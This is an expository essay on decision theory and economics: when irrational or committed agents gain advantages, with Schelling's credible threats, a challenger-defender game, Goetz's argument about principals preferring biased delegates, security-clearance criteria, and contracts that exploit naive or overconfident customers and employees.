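# When Irrational Agents Have the Advantage, and Whether Anyone Should Prefer Them

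## Rationality, dispositions and credible threats

In decision theory, game theory and economics, an agent is anyone or anything that makes decisions, and a rational agent is, roughly, one whose choices serve its own goals as well as they can. Most people would want this quality in somebody who acts for them, such as a lawyer or a manager. Yet people also avoid provoking a man known for taking revenge at any cost to himself, even by parking across his drive. He gets this protection without calculating anything, while his more reasonable neighbour lacks it because everyone knows he will grumble and let it go.

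The economist Thomas Schelling, who worked on bargaining and nuclear deterrence, generalized the point about the vengeful man. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), he argued that being unavoidably and visibly rational is not always an advantage in a conflict. Myerson (2009), in *Learning from Schelling's Strategy of Conflict*, calls the book a classic of social theory with a fundamental influence on game theory. If Schelling is right, anyone choosing a representative faces a problem, because the competent candidate and the feared one may be different people. How hard the problem is depends a good deal on what "rational" means, and the word covers less than it seems to.

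### What counts as rational

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) explains instrumental rationality as adopting suitable means to one's ends. Way, in *Instrumental Rationality*, gives the example of a person who decides to give up smoking. It would be rational for them to stop buying cigarettes and to see less of other smokers, and irrational to take no step towards quitting.

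Decision theorists make the idea exact by using numbers, called utilities, to represent an agent's preferences. Outcomes, and gambles over outcomes, get higher numbers the more the agent prefers them. The expected utility of an act is the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each weighted by the probability the agent gives it. For example, a half chance of utility 10 and a half chance of 0 has an expected utility of 5, so it is better than a certain 4. An agent is instrumentally rational if, at each decision, it chooses the act with the highest expected utility given its own goals and beliefs.

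A rational agent need not be selfish. Goetz (2009), in *Rationalists lose when others choose*, a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, first defined rationality as optimising expected "selfish" utility, but removed the word "selfish" after many readers objected. He had meant only that an agent pursues its own utility function and nobody else's. A mother who most wants her children to be healthy has her own utility function too, and she is rational if she pursues that wish well. Rasmusen (2005), in the textbook chapter *Dynamic Games with Symmetric Information*, extends the point to odder tastes, noting that game theorists do not call a person irrational for preferring leisure to money or wanting to be dictator of the world.

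A rational agent's goals also don't have to be good. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry describes a madman who wants above all to start a nuclear war and intends to press a button that he knows will start one. His intentions fit his aims and beliefs perfectly. Some philosophers would add that he has no reason to press the button, because reasons come from what is valuable and not from what he happens to want, but that is a criticism of his ends. The same entry describes a woman who wants a gin and tonic and reaches for a bottle that, unknown to her, holds petrol. Mixing the drink is rational given what she believes, even though it is a terrible idea. So a principal who complains that a rational delegate served him badly may really be objecting to its goals or to what it knew.

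### The many ways to fall short

Schelling warned against lining decision-makers up on a single scale from complete rationality to complete irrationality. Rationality, he wrote, is "a collection of attributes", and an agent can lack one of them and keep the rest. The failures he had in mind include:

- values that are disorderly or contradict one another;
- faulty calculation;
- an inability to receive messages, or to communicate efficiently;
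- random or haphazard influences on how someone reaches a decision or passes it on;
- decisions by a group whose members have different values and whose organisation does not make them act as one.

Schelling wrote that Hitler, the French Parliament, the radar operators at Pearl Harbor and the American electorate might all be irrational, but not in the same way.

Each defect also affects an opponent differently. A threat works only on someone who can understand it, which is why Schelling says that threats often fail to control madmen and small children. Faulty calculation protects a person less reliably, since it helps only when the errors make him more willing to fight. A man who wrongly believes that a fight would do him little harm can make credible threats, while one who exaggerates the harm gives way even sooner than a good calculator would. Contradictory values may make a person hard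 to predict, but that leaves an opponent unsure what he will do rather than certain that he will hit back.

Schelling also counted things outside a person's mind among the attributes of rationality, such as a working hearing aid, a reliable postal service and the rationality of one's partners. A man might escape extortion by drugging his own brain, but it could work equally well to move somewhere conspicuously remote, have his assets legally impounded or break the hand he uses to sign cheques. On the strict definition, most of these people remain rational. The man with the broken hand chooses as well as he ever did, but from fewer options. Schelling allows for this, and says only that a theorist can represent such defences as impairments of rationality. The strict definition is still worth keeping because it separates an agent that chooses badly from one that can no longer choose what its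 enemies want. Some of the advantages credited to irrationality come simply from having fewer options.

### Acts, dispositions and other people

Retaliating against someone who cheated you is an act. A disposition is a settled tendency to act in a certain way in certain circumstances, and a person can have one all his life without ever acting on it. An avenger is an agent disposed to retaliate when wronged, even if retaliating then does it more harm than good. A threat-ignorer is an agent disposed not to give in to threats, even when giving in would be better for it. In both cases the act has a downside for the agent, but the disposition may benefit it, and that benefit can come without the agent ever having to act. Schelling observed that the more certain a person is to carry out a threat, the less likely he is to have to.

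The earnings depend on other people. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Game Theory* compares kicking a rock down a hill with kicking a person down it. The rock's weight and the slope determine what happens to the rock, but the person can prepare to dodge or kick back, depending on what he expects the kicker to do. A counterparty is someone who, like that person, adjusts to what he expects of the agent he is dealing with. A principal is the party who chooses, hires or builds a delegate and bears the results of what it does.

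Principals want competent delegates, and this preference is best justified when the work doesn't involve people who anticipate the delegate's behavior. Vengefulness does not help a surveyor measure a field, for example. Counterparties are cautious around avengers and would much rather they were reasonable. A principal comes to care about that caution only when his delegate has to deal with people who anticipate what it will do.

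Whether retaliation is rational also depends on whether the parties will meet again. In a repeated encounter, a perfectly rational agent may retaliate because fighting now may make the other side more restrained later. Schelling describes a party that stands firm on a small matter because the other side would otherwise revise its estimate of that party in their remaining negotiations. Many of Goetz's readers made the same argument when he called revenge irrational. He conceded the point for repeated dealings, but replied that he needed only one case in which someone has to decide on revenge with no later round to benefit from it. This one-shot encounter is harder for the avenger, but it shows more clearly what his disposition does.

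### The challenger and the defender

Suppose a defender holds something and a challenger wants a share of it. The challenger moves first, and either leaves the defender alone or challenges him. If she challenges, he either yields or retaliates. They will never meet again, and nobody else is watching. Both players know the payoffs, which are utilities and so already include everything each player cares about.

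| What happens | Challenger gets | Defender gets |
|---|---|---|
| She leaves him alone | 0 | 10 |
| She challenges, he yields | 5 | 4 |
| She challenges, he retaliates | −5 | 1 |

Game theorists solve such a game by backward induction. In *Game Theory*, Turocy and von Stengel (2003) define this as finding the best last moves for the players who make them, taking those choices as given and working back to the beginning. The last move here is the defender's. Once the challenger has challenged him, he can no longer get 10, only 4 by yielding or 1 by retaliating, so a rational defender yields. The challenger knows that he is rational and expects this before she moves. She would get 5 from challenging and 0 from leaving him alone, so she challenges and he ends up with 4.

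If the defender is instead an avenger, and the challenger knows he is certain to retaliate, challenging him would bring her −5, so she leaves him alone and he gets 10. That is 6 more than the rational defender gets, and he has not had to retaliate. If she challenged him anyway, through ignorance or by mistake, he would get 1, whereas the rational defender would get 4. Whether the disposition is worth having depends on how often that happens.

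The rational defender makes no error, since he picks the better of his two options when his turn comes. He does badly because the challenger foresaw his choice and acted on it before his turn. The result also depends on the challenger's own rationality. If she never looked ahead, she would challenge both men, and the avenger would do worse than the rational defender.

A closely related game in economics is Rasmusen's textbook example "Entry Deterrence I", in which a newcomer decides whether to enter a market held by a single firm. If the newcomer stays out, it gets 0 and the incumbent gets 300. If it enters and the incumbent shares the market, the newcomer gets 40 and the incumbent 50. If the incumbent starts a price war instead, the newcomer gets −10 and the incumbent 0. An old idea was that a monopolist could keep rivals out by threatening such a war. Economists of the Chicago School objected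 that the war would hurt the monopolist more than sharing would. Backward induction leads to the same conclusion, that the newcomer enters and the incumbent shares.

### Equilibrium and credibility

In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player would do at every point where they might have to move, including points that play never reaches. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, such that no player can do better by changing only their own. The challenger-defender game has two Nash equilibria in which neither player randomises. In the first, she challenges and he plans to yield. She would drop from 5 to 0 by leaving him alone, and he would drop from 4 to 1 by retaliating. In the second, she leaves him alone and he plans to retaliate if she challenges. She would drop from 0 to −5 by challenging, and he gets 10 whatever he plans, because he never has to act on the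 plan.

A rational defender's plan to retaliate can pass this test and seem to secure him the avenger's 10, but he would abandon the plan once challenged. Game theorists therefore use a stricter test, subgame perfect equilibrium, which Reinhard Selten proposed in 1965. It requires the strategies to also form an equilibrium in each part of the game that could be played by itself, including the part that begins after a challenge. In that part, the defender's only equilibrium choice is to yield. Rasmusen also argues that if there is even a tiny chance that the challenger will move against the defender by mistake, the defender does strictly better by planning to yield.

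A threat or promise is credible if others have reason to believe that whoever made it would carry it out. If the rational defender announces that he will retaliate, the challenger has good reason to ignore him. Schelling distinguishes this sort of threat from one made by someone who would prefer to fight if attacked. That person is only reporting his incentives when he says he will fight, so his threat needs no special help to be credible. The difficult threats are those that the threatener would not want to carry out either before the event or after it.

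A rational agent can sometimes make even these threats credible through commitment, which means giving up the ability to choose otherwise later so that others will act differently now. Schelling's example is a buyer to whom a house is worth $20,000 and who wants to pay $16,000. If he makes an enforceable bet with a third party that he will forfeit $5,000 should he pay more, and the seller sees it, the seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The defender could similarly deposit 4 with a third party, who keeps it if he yields. Yielding would then bring him 0 and retaliation would still bring 1, so he would retaliate. The challenger therefore leaves him alone, and he gets his deposit back along with the 10. Schelling points out that such arrangements can fail because the seller may pay the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from his bet. The challenger could try the same with whoever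 holds the deposit.

A threat can also become credible because of what the threatener wants, even if he is entirely rational. Rasmusen works through a lawsuit in which the plaintiff has a one-in-ten chance of winning 100. Filing costs him 3, a trial costs him another 14, and the trial would cost the defendant 50. An ordinary plaintiff will not spend 14 to win an average of 10, so the defendant refuses to settle and the plaintiff gives up. A malicious plaintiff also takes pleasure in the defendant's losses, which he values at a tenth of their size. A trial would cost the defendant 60 on average, including the award, so it is worth an extra 6 to this plaintiff, or 16 in total. He would therefore spend the 14 to go to trial, and the defendant settles for about 31 if they split the difference.

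A defender who valued revenge at more than 3 would be like this plaintiff, since retaliation would then be his best choice. The avenger is different because his payoffs of 4 and 1 already include any satisfaction he takes in hitting back, and he would hit back anyway. Philosophers dispute whether that makes his retaliation irrational, given what the disposition earns him. He has less to fake than a calculating man would. Schelling considered whether a threatener might pretend to a desire for revenge strong enough to outweigh the damage to himself, and thought the option "probably most readily available to the truly revengeful".

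## Why a principal with shared goals should want a rational delegate

Goetz mentioned revenge only in passing. *Rationalists lose when others choose* is mainly about people who choose other people, such as employers, lovers and officials who grant security clearances. He argued that these people would rather not choose somebody fully rational, even when there is no enemy or threat. If he is right, a principal has reason to avoid rational delegates even in work like the surveyor's, where nobody reacts to the delegate's temperament.

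### Goetz's argument

The argument runs in four steps:

1. Almost everyone depends on more powerful people who control something they need, such as a job. Those people decide who gets it.
2. Powerful people want their own goals achieved, so they prefer anyone with a bias in their favour.
3. A rational agent acts to achieve its own goals.
4. So the powerful select against rationality, or leave it out when they build the agents that serve them.

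Goetz thought people would prefer an agent biased in their favour to a rational one, however kind the rational one was. A boss who can get a self-sacrificing employee has no reason to settle for an unselfish one, because a rational agent looks for a fair bargain, whereas an irrational one may accept a bargain that favours the boss. He asked readers to compare two people who make decisions in the same way, except that one also favours the person choosing, rather than a clear-headed stranger and a devoted fool. He thought most people would rather deal with the one who favours them.

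He wrote that employers and lovers would both rather have someone "irrationally altruistic". He also argued that you would rather give a security clearance to a man who loves his country emotionally than to one who loves it rationally, because the rational patriot might reach the opposite conclusion on learning "one new fact".

This selection can happen only if the chooser can tell the candidates apart. Goetz expected that to become easier as brain scans began to reveal how much weight people give to the welfare of others, and as agents began to show each other their source code. He predicted that agents under this pressure would become less like individuals and more like "subroutines" (pieces of a computer program that each do one job for the rest of it) of whoever chose them, and he gave the ant as an example from nature.

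### Goals and competence

Many readers objected to the step from "its own goals" to "against mine". One wrote that powerful people have "simply no reason" to favour irrationality in those who serve them. Powerful people want someone who gets the job done, which depends on what that person is trying to achieve and how efficiently he pursues it. Rationality covers only the efficiency, which this reader thought was in many ways the less important of the two. He added that his lover probably does want him to achieve his goals, and that his employer is at worst indifferent to them, except where they help or hinder the employer's own.

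To separate a delegate's goals from his competence, suppose a principal gets 10 if a project goes ahead and 0 if it doesn't. Her delegate achieves his aim with probability *r*, which measures his competence. If he also wants the project to go ahead, her expected payoff is 10*r*. If he wants to stop it, she gets 10 only when he fails, so her expected payoff is 10(1 − *r*).

| Delegate's chance of achieving his aim | Principal expects, if he shares her aim | Principal expects, if he opposes it |
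|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.6 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.9 | 9 | 1 |

Raising the delegate's competence from 0.6 to 0.9 raises the principal's payoff by 3 if he shares her goals and lowers it by 3 if he works against them. She prefers a brilliant ally, who brings her 9, to a mediocre ally, who brings her 6, and prefers either to a brilliant saboteur, who leaves her with 1. Choosing the mediocre ally over the saboteur therefore doesn't show that she dislikes competence.

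Often the principal won't know whether her delegate shares her aim. If she thinks he does with probability *q*, she can expect 10[*qr* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *r*)]. This rises with his competence when *q* is above one half and falls when *q* is below. At *q* = 0.7, replacing the 0.6 delegate with the 0.9 delegate raises it from 5.4 to 6.6, but at *q* = 0.3 the same change lowers it from 4.6 to 3.4. So a principal who suspects that her delegate has other aims can have good reason to prefer a less competent one, even if she has nothing against reasoning itself.

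This doesn't require outright opposition either. In *Optimal Delegation with a Finite Number of States*, Anesi and Seidmann (2009) studied a principal who decides how much freedom to give a delegate with somewhat different preferences. They found that the principal preferred to appoint an amateur when the difference was of intermediate size.

### What Goetz conceded

Goetz acknowledged this difficulty in an addition to the post, where he wrote that the "real tricky point" was whether "irrational altruism" could mean anything other than a utility function that values altruism. He was willing to let readers drop the talk of bias and say instead that choosers select for people who value altruism highly. He thought the outcome was the same because the people chosen end up with less individuality either way.

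Employers who select for devotion can still get staff who are very good at their jobs, but selecting for bad reasoning gets them staff who book the wrong flights. Goetz's comparison can't support a preference for bad reasoning, because he asked readers to imagine two people who decide in the same way and differ only in whom they favour.

He also answered that something that pursues another's goals is no longer an agent, only a subroutine. One reader replied that he could want to help his spouse accomplish her goals without becoming her subroutine. The dispute is mostly about the word "agent". If a delegate who fully shares the principal's goals doesn't count as an agent, then no rational agent can fully share them, but the principal loses nothing by this and still wants the delegate to work well, just as programmers want their subroutines to work. Part of Goetz's worry remains, because people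 who need jobs may be under pressure to give up goals of their own. That may be a serious loss of independence, but they could still reason as well as before.

One kind of favourable bias really is irrational. A person may keep his own goals and yet act against them to somebody else's benefit, like an employee who wants more money, knows he would get it if he asked, and never asks. His employer profits from this failure, but only because their goals differ. An employer who wanted him to be well paid would tell him to ask.

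Whether lovers should want each other to be rational depends on how much their goals overlap. One reader argued that if two people value each other's welfare about as much as their own, each will want the other to be rational, because they are pursuing almost the same thing. Suppose he can do her a favour that lowers his welfare by 4 and raises hers by 6. If each counts the other's welfare equally with their own, both value the favour at 6 − 4 = 2, so he does it and she is glad he reasoned correctly. If each counts the other's welfare at half, he values the favour at 3 − 4 = −1 and declines, while she values it at 6 − 2 = 4 and wishes he had miscalculated and done it. Most couples, and nearly all employers and employees, have goals that only partly overlap, so Goetz's examples have some force as descriptions of ordinary life, but they give no reason to want an irrational delegate when the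 goals are the same.

### The argument in full

That last claim needs more than shared goals. Here is the full set of conditions:

- **Shared goals.** The delegate ranks outcomes, and gambles over them, exactly as the principal does.
- **Information.** The delegate knows at least as much as the principal and weighs the evidence as she would.
- **No extra cost of deliberation.** Thinking the matter through costs neither of them more than some other way of deciding would.
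- **No reactions.** Nobody else behaves differently because of the kind of delegate she has chosen.

When all four hold, a rational delegate is at least as good for the principal as any other delegate with the same information and the same options.

Suppose a farmer lets a delegate decide whether to harvest today or wait a week for the crop to ripen. Harvesting today brings 6 for certain. Waiting brings 10 if the week stays dry and 0 if it rains. The delegate can see a forecast, which predicts a dry week half the time and rain the other half. After a dry forecast the chance of a dry week is 80%, and after a rainy forecast it is 20%.

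A rational delegate waits after a dry forecast, which is worth 8 on average, and harvests after a rainy one, which is worth 6, so the farmer can expect 7 overall. She can expect 6 from a delegate who always harvests, 5 from one who always waits, and 4 from one who reads the forecast backwards. No rule for using the forecast can beat 7, because the rational delegate already takes the better action after each forecast.

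The general proof works the same way. Let *u* be the utility function that the principal and delegate share, and let *s* be what the delegate learns. A rational delegate picks the act with the highest expected *u* given *s*. Any other delegate who learns *s* picks an act whose expected *u* is no higher. The rational delegate therefore does at least as well for every possible *s*, and so at least as well on average.

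"At least as good" allows ties. In a region where the forecast is always for rain, a delegate who harvests out of habit does as well as one who thinks about it. The claim is also about what the farmer can expect beforehand. A stubborn man who waits despite a forecast of rain will sometimes get a dry week and a harvest worth 10, but that chance would be a poor reason to hire him.

The farm also shows why each condition is there. Suppose the delegate prefers a large harvest to a small one, as the farmer does, but dislikes risk more than she does. He might take the certain 6 even after a dry forecast, and that would be rational by his own ranking of gambles, so agreement about outcomes alone isn't enough. Or suppose the farmer has seen a storm coming. Normally she would telephone the delegate, but if she can't reach him, a rational delegate who knows only the dry forecast will wait and lose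 the crop. She then has reason to want the man who always harvests, because he will save it.

The proof fails for a different reason when other people react to the delegate. It compares acts within a single situation, but a counterparty who knows what sort of delegate he faces can change the situation before the delegate acts. The challenger did this to the rational defender, who chose correctly but got 4, while an avenger would have got 10.

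Political scientists have a related rule, the ally principle, that a principal should pick the delegate whose preferences are closest to her own. It concerns whom to trust and more or less assumes the delegate is competent. Bendor and Meirowitz (2004), in *Spatial Models of Delegation*, complained that few models of delegation had gone beyond a core set of standard assumptions, and that researchers understood less about the reasons to delegate because they hadn't grasped how much different assumptions matter. The condition about how much effort thinking takes is a good example of an assumption that matters.

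### Who pays for the thinking

An ideal reasoner with unlimited time would consider everything, but one of Goetz's readers pointed out that an agent with limited time and computing power can stop short of that without being irrational. A delegate who gives the time and effort of thinking the same weight as the principal does will stop about where she would want him to. But if he alone bears that burden, he may stop sooner than she would like.

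*Optimally Biased Expertise* (Ilinov, Matveenko and colleagues, 2022) opens with an example in which a president appoints a minister to choose between two policies. Only one policy is right, and everybody gets 1 if the minister picks it and 0 if he doesn't. Before choosing, the minister can find out which is right, at a cost *c* to himself in time and effort and no cost to the president. The candidates for the post all want the right policy and differ only in how sure they are beforehand which one it is.

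Suppose the president is 80% sure which policy is right, and *c* is 0.3. A minister who shares her opinion expects 0.8 if he picks that policy without investigating. If he investigates, he is certain to get the policy right but ends up with 1 − 0.3 = 0.7. So he doesn't investigate, and the president expects 0.8. A minister who thinks the chances are even expects 0.5 from guessing and 0.7 from investigating, so he investigates and the president gets 1.

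The president therefore does better with a minister who disagrees with her, although both men are rational and want the same result. If investigating were easier, with *c* at 0.1, either man would investigate, and she would have no reason to prefer one over the other.

In this small example, the completely undecided minister is always at least as good as any other. Ilinov and colleagues then let the delegate choose what to learn and how much, with the effort required depending on how much uncertainty he expects to remove. A delegate whose starting opinion differs from the principal's now looks for different evidence, and his final decisions become less like the ones she would have made. She has to weigh this against the extra work he does. The best delegate leans the same way as she does, but less strongly.

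An irrational delegate could also help the president. Suppose a minister shares her 80% confidence but can't leave a question unsettled. He investigates anyway and gets 0.7 when he could have had 0.8, which is a mistake by his own standards, but the president gets 1. This is an exception to the rule that a principal should want a rational delegate, and it arises because the minister alone bears the burden of checking while the president shares in the result. She doesn't need a compulsive minister, though, because a rational one with an open mind gives her the same benefit.

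### What a security clearance is for

The security clearance is Goetz's best example, because governments care a great deal about the feelings of the people they trust with secrets. They might want loyalty, predictability or irrationality, and his example doesn't distinguish between them.

American officials have wanted loyalty. *Executive Orders*, a list on the website of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, includes a 1953 order requiring government employees to be of "complete and unswerving loyalty to the United States". The U.S. Army's *Allegiance to the United States* calls for "unquestioned allegiance" from anyone who wants a clearance. In terms of the four conditions, both demands concern goals.

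The officials who grant security clearances look for good reasoning as well. Under *SEAD 4* (2017), the directive that sets the American criteria, they consider a person's honesty, discretion, "sound judgment" and reliability alongside his loyalty. Its detailed guidelines count several failures of self-control against an applicant. Heavy drinking is a concern because it often leads to questionable judgment and uncontrolled impulses, and unpaid debts are partly because they may indicate poor self-control. Compulsive gambling and impulsive, paranoid or bizarre behaviour can also disqualify someone. Governments would be unlikely to screen for these things if they wanted loyal people who reasoned badly.

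Some of the same rules also guard against people who reason well but whose goals or circumstances worry officials. An applicant who is deep in debt is at greater risk of doing something illegal to raise money, and that could be a sensible choice if he cares more about keeping his house than about protecting his country's secrets.

The remaining case is Goetz's rational patriot, who might turn against his country after learning one new fact. A reader asked how loving one's country rationally differs from loving it emotionally. The rational patriot may support his country only because he believes it best protects something else, such as liberty or his pension. A new fact could then turn him, but only because his country's success was never an ultimate goal for him. If it is an ultimate goal, new facts will change his view of how to serve his country but not his attachment to it.

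Another reader said he would doubt the rationality of anybody who changed his beliefs greatly because of any single new fact, since one report is much more likely to be wrong or misunderstood than the whole of a person's previous experience. This is sensible about most reports, but not all. An intelligence officer who gets solid proof that his superior is working for the enemy should immediately change many of his beliefs. His country would want him to, because a patriot whose feelings kept him from believing the proof would go on handing documents to that superior.

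The argument from predictability is harder to dismiss. Goetz held that a person who does your will because he enjoys it, or has an irrational bias towards it, is more reliable than one who does it only as long as "his calculus" tells him to. One reader replied that if you could see the calculus, you could work out the “calculating” person's future decisions yourself, more easily than you could predict the other's. Goetz thought it plainly false that calculation is easier to predict than a fixed response to a stimulus.

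He is probably right that the single acts of a guard dog that barks at every stranger are easier to predict than a detective's. But a principal who shares the detective's goals can expect good results without predicting his next act. A burglar can also predict the dog, and can use food to distract it. Clearance officials have a similar worry about people, so under *SEAD 4* they look for conduct that would give a foreign intelligence service a means of manipulation or duress.

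In some jobs the principal does need to know the delegate's next act, because other people's plans depend on it. *Bayesians vs. Barbarians*, a post that one of Goetz's readers cited against him, compares two armies. In one, the privates know nothing of tactics and follow orders. In the other, everybody understands tactics and has better ideas than the orders. The post questions whether the ignorant army would win, since soldiers who really understood war would know that an uncoordinated mob gets slaughtered. A rational soldier who shares the army's goal will see that being where the others expect him is worth more than his own better idea, so he will usually obey.

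Real people fall well short of this. The same reader who defended the visible calculus admitted that calculating correctly and then reliably acting on the result is a high standard for people. He wrote that it is an empirical question whether someone who partly meets that standard is more or less reliable than someone who never tried. Goetz's example may well be true of some half-rational people, who can argue themselves out of a promise but can't see why they should keep it.

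An official has to decide whom to trust without knowing who is loyal, and a capable traitor does far more harm than a capable loyal employee does good. Suppose that a loyal employee with competence *r* is worth 10*r* to the government, while a disloyal one does 90*r* of harm. If the chance that an employee stays loyal is *q*, he is worth *r*(100*q* − 90) on average, so greater competence helps only if *q* is above 0.9. This fits the rule in the U.S. Army's *Adjudicative Guidelines* that officials resolve any doubt about a person in favour of national security.

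Suppose the official is considering two candidates. One has competence 0.9, and she thinks he is 95% likely to stay loyal. The other has competence 0.6, and she thinks he is 99% likely to stay loyal. The first is worth 4.5 and the second 5.4, so she clears the second, as Goetz would have predicted. But a candidate with competence 0.9 whom she thought 99% likely to stay loyal would be worth 8.1, and she would clear him before either of them.

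## When a principal gains from mistakes or from a refusal to calculate

The official who grants clearances distrusts some capable people because they may be disloyal. A casino benefits more directly from other people's failings, since it can make money whenever a customer misjudges how much he will gamble. The customer doesn't act for the casino, but economists who study contracts still call the casino the principal and the customer the agent, and analyze his contract with the same tools as an employee's. The argument that a principal should want a rational delegate doesn't apply here, because it assumes shared goals and the customer's goals conflict with the casino's.

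### Contracts for people who misjudge themselves

Kőszegi, in *Behavioral Contract Theory*, uses the term "exploitative contracting" for contracts whose main purpose is to profit from the other party's mistakes. Eliaz and Spiegler (2006), in *Contracting with Diversely Naive Agents*, give an example. A casino visitor wants to play a slot machine once and would pay up to $6. Once he has tried the machine, he will pay up to $5 for each of ten more games. The casino offers him either a standard fare of $6 per game or a promotion in which the first game is free and ten more cost $49.99.

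A naive visitor doesn't expect his tastes to change, so he thinks he will play once under either deal. He takes the promotion because it looks like a free game. After that game he finds that ten more are worth $50 to him, so he pays the $49.99. By his original tastes, he has paid $49.99 for an experience worth $6.

A sophisticated visitor knows how the first game will affect him, so he chooses the standard fare. At $6 a game, he will stop after one, because another is then worth only $5 to him. The casino has sold him a way to control himself, but it earns $6 from him instead of $49.99.

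Most people are somewhere in between. Let θ be the probability that a visitor assigns to his tastes staying the same. He values the promotion at 6θ − 43.99(1 − θ) and the standard fare at 0, so he takes the promotion only if θ is above 0.88. A visitor who sees even a one-in-five chance of getting hooked will turn it down. Eliaz and Spiegler work out the best set of contracts for a monopolist who can't see any customer's θ but knows how common each value is. The more sophisticated customers all get the same contract, which holds them to what they wanted at the outset. The more naive ones get exploitative contracts, and the firm profits more from a customer the more naive he is.

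By the strict definition, even the naive visitor may be rational. Like the woman who reached for the petrol, he acts on a false belief, though his is about himself. The belief could still be irrational if he has been to many casinos and ignored what happened. Eliaz and Spiegler point out that their mathematics only requires the firm and the customer to disagree. They assume the firm is right because its marketing experts probably know more about temptation than some of its customers.

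The casino does value the mistake itself. If the visitor had been right and stopped after one game, the casino would have given him that game for nothing. But it doesn't benefit from irrationality in general, since a visitor who couldn't compare prices might miss the promotion.

### What gym members paid

Gym members tend to make the opposite error to the gambler's, expecting to do more of something than they will. DellaVigna and Malmendier, in *Paying Not to Go to the Gym*, studied 7,752 members of three health clubs in New England over three years. At two of the clubs, the usual choices were:

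- a monthly contract at $70 to $85, which renewed itself until the member cancelled;
- an annual contract at ten times the monthly fee, which expired unless the member signed up again;
- a ten-visit pass for $100.

A pass cost $10 a visit, so someone who pays $80 a month should expect to go at least eight times. The 866 people who began with a monthly contract and had little or no subsidy from an employer paid about $75 a month over their first six months and went 4.36 times a month, which comes to $17.27 a visit. Four out of five would have saved money by paying per visit. Among those who joined before October 1997, the average loss over the whole membership was $614 out of $1,423 spent.

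These prices alone don't prove that anyone misjudged himself. A person who knows he is lazy might buy a flat-rate membership on purpose, because each further visit is then free. Others may dislike paying every time. But neither motive explains why monthly members, who paid extra for the right to cancel at any time, were 17% more likely than annual members to stay beyond a year. For those who quit, the contract also ended an average of 2.31 full months after their last visit.

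DellaVigna and Malmendier also asked 48 gym users in a shopping mall how often they would go to the gym in the following month. The users predicted 9.50 visits on average, compared with 4.17 actual visits in the club data. This comparison is rough because the survey was small and the researchers couldn't check how often those same people went. DellaVigna and Malmendier think overconfidence is the simplest explanation of their results as a whole, but accept that pressure from sales staff could explain most of them.

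### Competition and learning

A firm keeps the profit from a customer's mistake only if its rivals don't compete it away. Suppose a second casino opens next door and offers the naive visitor the same promotion plus $10 in cash for walking in. The first casino can then offer $20. If running the machines costs nothing, the bidding could continue until the visitor gets nearly $50 at the door. He would still play eleven games without meaning to, but neither casino would earn much from him.

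Competition can therefore remove the profit without correcting the mistake. Eliaz and Spiegler describe a 2004 model by DellaVigna and Malmendier in which firms charge less than cost for each use of an "investment good" and more than cost for each use of a "leisure good". Exercise is an investment good because the effort comes before the benefit. In the model, this pricing survives competition. Health clubs in the Boston area also had many competitors, and 87 of the 97 clubs that DellaVigna and Malmendier surveyed there offered a monthly contract.

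Learning can reduce the mistake itself. Annual members also overpaid at first, at $15.22 a visit over their first year. When their contract ran out, they had to decide whether going to the gym was worth another year's fee. Average attendance was 27% higher in the second year, perhaps because members had learned how often they actually went and those who seldom did had left. Over their whole time at the club, people who started with an annual contract paid about what they would have paid using passes. Monthly members never had to make this decision, and they lost hundreds of dollars.

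Longer contracts can also reduce the harm. In *Long-Term Contracting with Time-Inconsistent Agents*, Gottlieb and Zhang (2021) studied consumers who give immediate pleasures more weight than they had planned to, and don't foresee that they will. The paper found that the welfare loss from this bias disappears as the contract gets longer, whether firms or consumers have the bargaining power. The result fails if firms don't know how strong a customer's bias is, or can't offer exclusive contracts. Casinos can't stop visitors from gambling elsewhere, so the result doesn't seem to apply to them.

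### Overconfident employees

An employer can also profit when an employee misjudges himself. In *Overconfidence and Moral Hazard*, De la Rosa (2007) considers an employer who can't observe how hard her employee works, so she pays him a salary plus a bonus if his project succeeds. They disagree about how likely success is, and each keeps their own estimate despite knowing the other's.

Suppose that working hard costs the employee 10 and raises the chance of success from 40% to 60%, and that he could get 50 elsewhere. If he judges the chances accurately, the bonus must be at least 50 to make the effort worthwhile, because hard work raises his chance of getting it by 20 percentage points. A bonus of 50 is worth 30 to him on average if he works hard, so he also needs a salary of 30 to cover his effort and match what he could get elsewhere.

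An overconfident employee believes that his effort raises the chance of success from 40% to 80%. A bonus of 25 is enough to make him work. He expects to win it four times out of five, so he will accept the job for a salary of 40.

| Employee and bonus | Salary | Employer pays on average | Employee really gets, after the cost of effort |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate, bonus of 50 | 30 | 60 | 50 |
| Overconfident, bonus of 25 | 40 | 55 | 45 |
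| Overconfident, bonus of 50 | 20 | 50 | 40 |

De la Rosa calls the fall in the necessary bonus from 50 to 25 the incentive effect. But the employer in this example saves even more by raising the overconfident man's bonus back to 50. Each extra 10 of bonus is worth 8 to him and costs her only 6 on average, so she can cut his salary by 8 and keep the difference. De la Rosa calls this the wager effect, because the two are in effect betting against each other on the project.

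The table leaves out the employee's dislike of risk, which limits the betting in de la Rosa's model. A large bonus makes his income uncertain, and the employer has to compensate him for that. If he is only slightly overconfident, the compensation would cost her more than she could win from the bet, so she offers the smallest bonus that will make him work. The more he overrates his effort, the smaller that bonus is. If he is very overconfident, the bet is worth making, and she offers a larger bonus than she needs to. The published version, *Overconfidence and moral hazard* (2011), again finds that the incentive effect dominates when overconfidence is moderate.

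The advantage also reverses if the employee is overconfident about the wrong thing. De la Rosa imagines a man who thinks he has the "Midas touch", so that any project he joins is bound to succeed. If he believes that hard work would raise the chance of success only from 90% to 95%, he won't work hard unless the bonus is at least 200.

In the table, the overconfident employee ends up with less than the 50 he could have had elsewhere. Foschi and Santos-Pinto (2021), in *Subjective Evaluation Contracts for Overconfident Workers*, also found that a worker who overestimates a project's chance of success can be exploited. When several employers compete for one employee in de la Rosa's model, however, their expected profits fall to zero. An employee who slightly overrates the value of his effort is then better off than a realist, because he gets the same average pay with less risk. Here overconfidence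 makes somebody better off without making anybody worse off, a possibility that the survey *Overconfidence in Labor Markets* (2022) raises.

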